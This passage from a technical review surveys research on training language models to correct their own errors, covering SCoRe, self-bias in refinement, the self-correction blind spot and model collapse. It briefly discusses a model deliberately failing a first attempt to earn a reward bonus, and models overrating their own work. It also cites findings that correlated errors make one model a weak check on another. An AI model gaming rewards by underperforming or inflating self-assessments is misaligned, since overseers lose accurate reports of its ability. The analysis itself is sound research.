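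Cheng and colleagues also tested a remedy that resembles agent-sampled pairs. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples that combined a wrong draft, a verdict that it was wrong, and a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. Other examples taught it to reuse correct drafts. With a wrong draft in the prompt, accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, although this set had only ten problems. On three other competition sets, it rose by 2 to 7 points. All four scores stayed below the original model's scores with no draft, and fine-tuning lowered accuracy when the draft was correct.

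### The closest head-to-head test

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of data on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The model answers a mathematics problem, then is told that its solution might contain an error and asked to correct it if so. It isn't told whether its first answer was right.

Kumar and colleagues built the first dataset by having the starting model answer and revise under this prompt, then keeping the cases in which a wrong answer became right. The paper calls training on these zero-shot corrections STaR. For the second dataset, Pair-SFT (supervised fine-tuning), they paired wrong answers with right answers sampled separately. They also made a version of each dataset with added examples in which both answers were right. The table gives percentages of 500 test problems from MATH, a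 collection of competition problems. The last row is SCoRe, the paper's proposed reinforcement-learning method.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
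| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Training on pairs beat training on filtered corrections by 16 points, entirely because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did so 18 times after training on pairs and 98 times after training on filtered corrections. Both models fixed wrong answers on 27 of the 500 problems (5.4%).

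Neither of the original datasets contained a right first answer, so neither showed the model when to leave an answer alone. The difference may come from how each dataset was made. The corrections record how the starting model responds to a hint that it made an error, and it usually responds by changing many right answers to wrong ones. The second answer in a pair is just another first attempt, which will usually be right too if the model can solve the problem.

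With right-to-right examples added, the two datasets performed about equally well. The STaR model spoiled only 11 answers, but it also fixed only 13, about half as many as before. The Pair-SFT model neither fixed nor spoiled any. Even plain Pair-SFT's gain of 1.8 points could be chance, since it comes from 27 fixed answers and 18 spoiled ones. The mix of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than their source.

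### Behaviour collapse and distribution shift

Kumar and colleagues attribute the weak results to two problems. One is behaviour collapse, where the model learns to leave its first answer almost unchanged. To detect it, they counted the edits needed to turn each first answer into the second and divided by the combined length of the two. The base model sometimes rewrote much of its answer, while the fine-tuned models made few edits and often none. This is consistent with the 98 answers that the STaR model spoiled, because even a small edit can change the final result.

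Small models may repeat their first answer almost unchanged even before any correction training. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models to revise their Python programs. When the revised program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the original in 93% of cases for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The other problem is distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and those the trained model makes. Kumar and colleagues had the Pair-SFT model correct two sets of first answers, the starting model's and its own. As training went on, it got better at correcting the starting model's answers, including some on problems outside the training set, but much worse at correcting its own.

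A similar contrast appeared in code, using Gemini 1.0 Pro. On a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, pair training raised the repair rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. On HumanEval, a coding test in which the model revised its own programs, the pair-trained model's second attempt lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas the base model's raised it by 3.0. Part of the contrast arises because the fixed set contained no correct programs that revision could break. But pair training also reduced the share of HumanEval problems that the model fixed, from 7.9% to 4.3%.

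Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that closely imitating a model's mistakes may not be enough to teach self-correction. They inserted artificial errors into worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, then trained three small models to write "Ah! I made a mistake" followed by the correct step. For multiplication, they checked that their program could reproduce more than 95% of the errors that models actually made.

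The trained models recognised artificial errors well but often missed natural ones, which came from models trained only on correct solutions. Recognition fell from 94% to 8% for a Qwen model on Sudoku and from 83% to 20% for a Gemma model on multiplication. On multiplication, the Qwen model recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to correct artificial errors but not the errors it tends to make in a particular context. Until training changes the agent, agent-sampled pairs avoid part of this problem because their mistakes come from the agent.

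### How SCoRe trains a second attempt

Fresh sampling during reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift, because the model always practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent behaviour collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped proposing a different second answer. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

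SCoRe trains in two stages to make repetition less attractive. The first stage maximises

E[r(y₂) − β₂ · KL(first answers now ‖ first answers of the base model)]

where r(y₂) is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL measures how far the model's probabilities for its first answer have moved from those of the base model, and β₂ sets the size of the penalty. The model has to keep its first answers roughly as they were, so it can earn more reward only by improving the second.

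The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one. The second answer earns

r(y₂) + α[r(y₂) − r(y₁)]

with α set to 10. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 11, keeping a right answer earns 1, leaving a wrong answer wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 10. The bonus could tempt a model to fail the first time on purpose. But in SCoRe the first answer gets credit only for its own correctness, so failing on purpose doesn't pay.

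With SCoRe, second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than first answers. The model corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 right ones wrong, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Its final accuracy was 10.2 points higher than Pair-SFT's, but 7.6 of those points came from better first answers. The gain between attempts fell to 2.2 points without the first stage, to 2.6 without the bonus, and to 2.2 when STaR replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage. Each drop is only about ten problems out of 500, so the contribution of each part is uncertain. Training only on single answers raised first-answer accuracy to 61.8%, but second answers were 2.4 points less accurate.

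The first stage also depends on the model already revising its answers. When Cho and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training broke down and the reward fell to zero. The second answer was almost a copy of the first, so the penalty that kept the first from changing probably kept the second from changing too. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to write second answers that differed from the first prevented the breakdown.

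The paper's own method, CoCoS, drops that penalty. It scores each program by the share of tests it passes, and rewards the improvement from one program to the next plus half the first program's score. On MBPP, the second attempt raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.2%.

### What carries over to a reflector

Most of the gap between STaR and Pair-SFT wouldn't arise in Re-ReST. Its reflector receives only attempts that failed the check, so it has no right answers to spoil, and the two datasets tied on fixing wrong ones. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it can matter to know which answers are wrong. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, to revise its answers to 500 MATH problems. Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 39.4% when the model had to judge its own answers, but rose to 57.0% when it was told which were wrong.

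Distribution shift is also a smaller problem in a single round of Re-ReST. The reflector corrects attempts by the same untrained agent that supplied its training pairs, which resembles the setting in which Pair-SFT did improve. A second round would require new pairs sampled from the improved agent.

The comparison by Kumar and colleagues has other limits as a guide to reflector data. STaR ran for three rounds and Pair-SFT for only one, so the extra rounds may explain part of the difference. All the models were versions of Gemini, and they tested the STaR dataset only on mathematics. The model also received no feedback, unlike Re-ReST's reflector. Feedback should improve zero-shot corrections more than paired ones, because the reflector can respond to it, whereas the agent wrote the right answer in each pair without seeing any feedback.

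With a reliable check, coverage is therefore a better reason to choose between the sources. Corrections can add tasks the agent never solves, and pairs can train a reflector on tasks it can't yet correct. Without a reliable check, the training set also needs examples that show the model when to leave an answer alone.

### Later evidence

Later studies test parts of this comparison, but they don't compare both kinds of data under equal conditions. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on examples containing a wrong answer, a short explanation of the error, and then the right answer. The starting model wrote the explanation with access to the right answer. On MATH problems, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 65.8% to 74.8%, compared with 70.4% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained only 1.6 points, and the newer Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.6.

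Reinforcement learning then brought the three models to between 61.0% and 77.8%, but their second answers added only 0 to 2 points. As with SCoRe, most of the benefit came from better first answers. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models judged answers more accurately when training gave about equal weight to right and wrong first answers, which again suggests that the mix matters.

Cho and colleagues tested a separate corrector, which is closer to Re-ReST's reflector. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MBPP, it raised accuracy from 43.8% to 48.8% by fixing the programs for 11.2% of problems and breaking correct ones for 6.2%. If an outside check had kept it from changing correct programs, the gain would have been 11.2 points. A single model trained on one-turn and two-turn examples gained only 0.2 points. With Llama-3.2-1B, however, the corrector lowered accuracy from 27.6% to 25.8%.

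Imitating verified corrections can also fail to improve correction. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on corrections by a teacher that had the solution. The trained models predicted unseen corrections better, but they didn't reliably recover from more errors, and their accuracy sometimes fell. The pilot had 125 questions for one model and 102 for the other. It used only questions that the starting model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, so it had the same gap in coverage as agent-sampled pairs.

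*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments that pushed a model off topic by altering its internal activations. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of recovery written by a stronger model made it try to correct itself more often but not succeed more often.

Other results are more favourable to supervised training. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), fine-tuning on examples of error correction reduced models' tendency to miss their own errors by 76%. *R³L* combines reinforcement learning with supervised training on verified corrections, and credits the supervised training with preserving the model's ability to reflect and retry.

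Zero-shot reflections can also be a starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had models reflect on answers that a check had marked wrong, then try again. If the second try succeeded, they rewarded only the words of the reflection. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 6.0% right on the first try and 10.2% after reflecting before it was trained. Training raised these figures to 34.9% and 45.0%. The share of failures that the model repaired rose from about 4% to 16%, so its reflections improved along with its first answers. The study didn't compare reflections with pairs, so it can't rank the two sources, but it shows that training can improve on zero-shot reflections. The method didn't work for every model; Llama-3.2-3B couldn't learn to correct its function calls.

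Reinforcement learning also did little for models that couldn't already reason well in the language of the task. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three models on mathematics problems in Korean, and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Each model was then given 100 of its earlier failures from each of two datasets, and it corrected 10% or fewer in five of the six tests and 29% in the other. Reinforcement learning worked better after fine-tuning had strengthened the models' reasoning in Korean. That fine-tuning used corrections written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the study doesn't show whether a model's own pairs or corrections could have worked as well.

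## Can a model see its own mistakes?

A reflector built from the same model as the agent may overlook the agent's mistakes, and there is evidence for two possible reasons. The model may lack the knowledge to recognise the mistakes, in which case a second copy will do no better than the first. Or it may have the knowledge but not apply it to text it has just written, in which case a copy that reads the text afresh could help.

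### Correction without outside feedback

By 2023, several methods seemed to show that models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the improvement depended on outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched an answer key. In the other, called intrinsic self-correction, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz.

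| Model | Task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without the answer key, every model ended less accurate than it started. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy on the quiz roughly halved after one review, perhaps because the wrong options often look relevant and a request to reconsider pushes the model toward one of them.

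Random guessing would also produce most of the gains with the answer key. Each quiz question has five options, so a program that guessed at random among the untried options would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in two rounds. That would bring accuracy to 87.9%, close to the model's 89.7%.

Some earlier gains came from the wording of the prompts. In one writing task, the model had to use every word on a list, and the review prompt gave clearer instructions than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the clear instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. A reflector with a better prompt than the agent's could likewise improve results without being any better at finding mistakes.

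### What has changed with reasoning models

Those experiments used models from 2023. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering and often catch mistakes as they do. Training can also directly improve a model's second attempt, as SCoRe did.

Some newer models do gain from unaided revision. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several tasks. The largest gains were on SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. Revision corrected its answers to 10.6% of the questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 9.3%.

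Other results are less favourable. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open-weight models, including some trained for reasoning. A second pass lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. The change in accuracy follows from a simple formula:

change = (1 − a) · r − a · h

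where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model started at 79.5% on GSM8K, fixed 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, for a gain of 6.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points, because it would have few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. A stronger model can therefore gain less from revision even if it is no worse at judging its answers.

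A reliable check removes the second term, because the reflector then receives only failed attempts and can't make a correct answer wrong. The result then depends on r, which may fall as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of a set of harder GSM8K problems but fixed only 5 of its 30 wrong solutions, while GPT-3.5 solved 66% and fixed 45 of 168. Li suggests that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper, such as misreading the problem instead of miscalculating. The evidence is thin, because 5 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 35%, and the models classified their own errors.

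The same experiments suggest that noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku labelled 10%. Yet they fixed similar shares, 27% and 29%. However, the test used only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution as wrong would have scored 100% at noticing errors.

### Self-bias in repeated refinement

A model that can't judge its work accurately may also judge it too kindly. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, define self-bias as the average gap between the score a model gives its own output and the output's true quality:

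self-bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − qᵢ)

where sᵢ is the model's score for output i, qᵢ is the true quality on the same scale, and n is the number of outputs. A positive value means that the model overrates itself.

In the main experiment, six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. Each model listed the errors in its own translation, which lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The model then used that list to revise the translation, and kept the revision only if it gave the revision a higher score. The process ran for ten steps. A program called BLEURT estimated true quality by comparing each translation with a reference translation.

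For three of the models, a graduate student also rated 50 of the Yoruba translations from before the first revision and after the tenth. Measured against these ratings, self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, so self-bias grew because the models' scores for their own work rose.

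One of the Yoruba sentences is about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 first translated it as a sentence about four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, which gets the animal, the age and the direction of the change wrong. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this translation −11. After two revisions, it read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes." The revisions had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and left all three errors in place, but GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect score of 0. The human rater still gave it −11.

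Some of the rise probably comes from how revisions are selected. Any judge makes random errors, and a model that keeps a revision only when it scores it higher than the previous version will tend to keep revisions it has overrated by chance. But self-bias was already between 8 and 20 points before the first revision, so this selection effect can't explain all of the bias.

The models may have been favouring their own style. Their revised translations were more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure, but no more accurate. Xu and colleagues also had three models paraphrase translations from a different system, and the models rated the paraphrases as improvements even though they were worse translations. A model's name can have a similar effect. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that models usually favoured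 whichever name the prompt assigned them, even a false one.

Larger model size and accurate outside feedback both reduced self-bias. In Llama 2, the bias of the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off after the fifth step, while the bias of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models kept growing. To provide the feedback, a separate program compared each translation with the reference and gave the model the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4 took two revisions to reach "We now have 4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic", which the human rater scored −1. GPT-4 could therefore translate the sentence almost perfectly, but had lacked accurate information about its errors.

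Inaccurate feedback can do harm. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model that was told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It treated the feedback as an instruction to change the answer.

### The self-correction blind spot

The results so far don't separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. *Self-Correction Bench*, by Ken Tsui, was designed to do so by placing the same error in two positions. In one, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model continues its own reply, which begins by saying that the answer is 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have the necessary knowledge.

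The blind spot is the proportion of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own output:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own output has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to real mistakes that language models had made in long mathematical solutions.

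Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of errors in its own output. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning mode on. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot, and some did better with errors in their own output than with other errors.

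Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data. People usually write and prefer polished answers, so a model sees few examples of someone making a mistake and then correcting it. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none of the words, such as "Wait" or "However", that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on such examples shrank the blind spot.

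Models also seem to have an internal signal for who is speaking. Tsui compared two models' internal activity when an error was in their own output with their activity when it was in a user's message. Subtracting the difference while a model processed its own error made it correct itself more often. "Wait" hardly changed the signal, so "Wait" probably works in some other way.

The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors and doesn't measure how many of their own natural mistakes models could catch. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The models may be unable to recognise the rest, whoever they are attributed to. The 4.3–10.8% range is the better guide for a reflector, which mostly deals with natural errors.

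In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to reject a wrong claim in its reasoning if the claim also appears elsewhere. They inserted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 into the model's reasoning, selected tasks in which the model continued without correcting it, and then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a calculator's response or a block of stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so in 86.7% of mathematics tasks when the memory block repeated it. At least one type of repetition made a statistically significant difference to the rejection rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

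Controls with Qwen2.5-72B tested whether repeating the claim had simply drawn attention to it. The model rejected the claim 16.7% of the time when the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. Adding a second copy inside the reasoning raised the rate by just 6.7 percentage points. A copy set apart by plain tags raised it to 40.0%, and labelling that copy as memory raised it to 70.0%. Separating the claim from the surrounding text therefore accounts for part of the effect, and the label accounts for the rest.

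The models' final answers didn't improve significantly. Often a model had recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. With 30 tasks per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Reasoning models had less to gain. GPT-OSS-20B already rejected 76.7% of the claims in its own reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them in a smaller test.

### Review in a fresh session

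If the conversation itself makes a model more lenient, a new conversation should help. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers then tested which patches worked and scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one.

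When a model rated its own patch in a new conversation, as part of the user's message, its AUROC for telling working patches from faulty ones was 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. With patches from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 however the conversation was arranged. Testing a model on another model's mistakes can therefore overstate how well it judges its own work.

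Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a weaker effect on a harder task. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of errors a review found with the share of its complaints that were justified. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh session could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over the single review, but it disappeared once Song averaged all the runs except one with unreliable records.

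The two studies' results may differ because rating a patch is easier than locating particular errors. The kind of error may also matter. Khullar and colleagues studied faults that arose while a model tried to write a working patch, whereas Song used errors that Claude had planted. Language is another possible factor, since the model wrote its fresh-session reviews in English and the others in Korean.

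### A different model as reviewer

A fresh session changes what a model reads but leaves the same gaps in its knowledge. A reflector based on a different model might fill some of those gaps, though probably fewer than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture, and that the overlap is greater among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

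A second model is a weaker check on the first if their errors are even modestly correlated. Suppose two models each misjudge 20% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of claims. With a correlation of 0.25, both are wrong on 8%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that correlation for 15 open-weight models judging the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but didn't reduce their shared blind spot. The errors of two copies of one model should overlap more, since the copies start with the same weights.

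### Consequences for reflector data

If nobody checks a model's reflections, its preferences enter the training data. GPT-4's mistranslation about the rats, which got a perfect score of 0, would rank among the best examples in the set. Generating more candidates can make this worse. Xu and colleagues had three models choose the best of several of their own translations. Self-bias rose from 8.75 with a single translation to 20.9 with the best of 32 for Llama-2-7B, and from 12.4 to 18.5 and from 14.8 to 18.5 for the other two models. They didn't train a model on the chosen translations, so the experiment shows that the data is biased but not how it would affect a trained model. Rewards based on a model's own confidence carry a similar risk.

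With a reliable check, as in Re-ReST, shared errors mainly reduce the number of usable corrections. But the model's preferences can still influence anything the check doesn't cover, such as an answer's style.

A separate reflector may also avoid part of the blind spot, because it reads the failed attempt as outside text instead of continuing from its own words. This is an inference from the experiments on blind spots and fresh sessions, as Dou and colleagues didn't compare the two arrangements in Re-ReST. The benefit in Re-ReST is probably small, because the check has already marked the attempt as failed and the reflector only has to find and repair the error. The reflector can also still copy the attempt's mistakes, since the wrong drafts that Cheng and colleagues put in their prompts pulled new solutions toward the same mistakes. A separate reflector should help more where there is no check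 and the model has to detect the error itself.

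## What happens when unchecked output is reused for training?

Without a check, a model's mistakes go straight into the training data for the next model. The next model copies many of them and adds its own, because it learns from a limited sample and fits it imperfectly. Repeating this creates a self-consuming loop, in which each model trains on earlier models' output. The loop can cause lasting damage, usually called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage, in which the model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output hardly resembles the original data and often varies much less. The same group first reported the effect in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*.

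### A bell curve that narrows

A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, is the easiest case to calculate. Its mean marks its centre, and its variance, σ², measures how widely values spread around that centre. In a simple imitation of a self-consuming loop, each round draws n values from the current curve and fits a new curve to them, which the next round then uses.

Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance between the sampled values and their own mean. That mean comes from the same values, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and the estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. The factor applies again in every round, so the expected variance after t rounds is

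σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, one round removes 1% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds leave about 37%. With n = 10,000, 100 rounds would leave 99%. Most chains of models lose more variance than these averages suggest. At n = 100, the median chain keeps about 13% after 100 rounds, and the average is higher because a few chains have unusually large variances.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the average variance over all chains at σ², but the variance of a typical chain still shrinks. Shumailov and colleagues proved that it goes to zero with probability 1. The random errors multiply from round to round, so a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the variance. At n = 100, the median chain now keeps about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise found that the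 spread vanishes after roughly n rounds.

The centre of the curve also drifts, because each new mean misses the previous one by a random amount. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, calculated the effect for a curve whose spread stays fixed. After t rounds with n values each, the expected squared error of the mean is t/n times the variance. With 100 values per round, the mean is typically off by one standard deviation after 100 rounds. If the sample doubles every round, the expected squared error never exceeds twice that of the first fit, but after ten doublings the sample is 1,024 times its original size. To keep the error bounded, the sample generally has to grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, and faster still if the estimation method is biased.

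### How rare cases vanish

For words, the loss is more abrupt. If a word makes up a share q of a text and the next training set contains M words drawn at random from it, the chance that the word is missing is (1 − q)^M. That chance is about 37% for a word expected to appear once, 5% for one expected to appear three times, and less than 0.01% for one expected to appear ten times. If the next model reproduces the proportions in its training set exactly, it gives a missing word zero probability, and the word never returns.

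Shumailov and colleagues show that this process ends with a single word making up the whole text, and that each word's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original text. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text. A larger corpus therefore doesn't protect a word that occurs in it only once.

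The same calculation applies to a model's habits. If 60% of its answers contain a faulty loop and nothing selects among them, the chain has a 60% chance of ending with the fault in every answer and a 40% chance of losing it altogether. Random sampling removes variety, but the fault's average frequency over many chains stays at 60%. That average rises only if something favors the fault round after round.

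### Errors from capacity and training

Sampling error is the only problem in these examples, and it disappears as the sample grows. Real models also have limited capacity, which causes a second kind of error. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks may be centred in the gap between them, where there are hardly any data. Shumailov and colleagues note that this error could occur only in the first round if there were no others. The next model could fit the first model's output perfectly, because that output follows a single bell curve.

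Even with unlimited data and a large enough model, imperfect training may miss the best fit because of how it searches or what it optimises. This error can recur in the same direction every round, which makes it a more likely cause of growing bias. For example, maximum likelihood underestimates variance on average. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimates speed up the loss of diversity and that removing the bias slows it.

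### Experiments on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, using Wikipedia articles. In each round, the current model read every block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the original articles and wrote the next 64. These continuations became the training set for the next model. As in most self-training, the prompts were real text and the model generated only the answers.

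Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Training later models on generated text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points, which left them worse than the model fine-tuned on real articles but still much better than before fine-tuning. When a random 10% of the original data stayed in each round, the increase was minor.

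Individual outputs could be much worse than the average implies. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, while the model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text that was very likely under the first model, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced.

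The way the models generated text probably contributed. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which follows the few most probable continuations and drops the rest, so unusual text disappeared before training began. Penalizing repeated phrases made the models worse, doubling their perplexity, so repetition was not the whole explanation.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) reports similar damage in image models trained from scratch in each round. When a StyleGAN2 model that generated faces trained only on the previous round's output, faint cross-hatched marks became more prominent with each generation, and the decline was clear within five. The marks may come from the network's design. If so, the error is directional, because every new model has the same design and adds the same marks. Handwritten digits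 generated by a second type of model were illegible by the tenth generation.

They also tested what happens when developers favour typical, good-looking images by hand-picking them or adjusting how the model samples. They call this sampling bias and represent it by a number λ between 0 and 1. For a bell curve with variance σ², each round draws from a curve with variance λσ² instead. At λ = 0.7, the expected variance falls to 17% of its original value in five rounds, whatever the sample size. Sampling error alone, with n = 100, would leave 95% after five rounds.

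In the image experiments, sampling bias kept the pictures realistic but made them lose variety faster. The digits stayed legible, but the images of each digit converged toward a single version. A selection step in self-training could reduce variety in the same way.

Keeping the original photographs in every round slowed the decline, and adding enough new ones each round could stop it. In a simulation with 100 new real values and 900 synthetic ones per round, the error settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model was.

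### Replacing data or adding to it

Most early experiments discarded each round's data before the next round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the data from every round. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, then generated a new set of the same size in each round. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so "real" here means only that they came from the original source. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories.

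| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, adding | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not tested |
| Llama-2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not tested |
| Llama-2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

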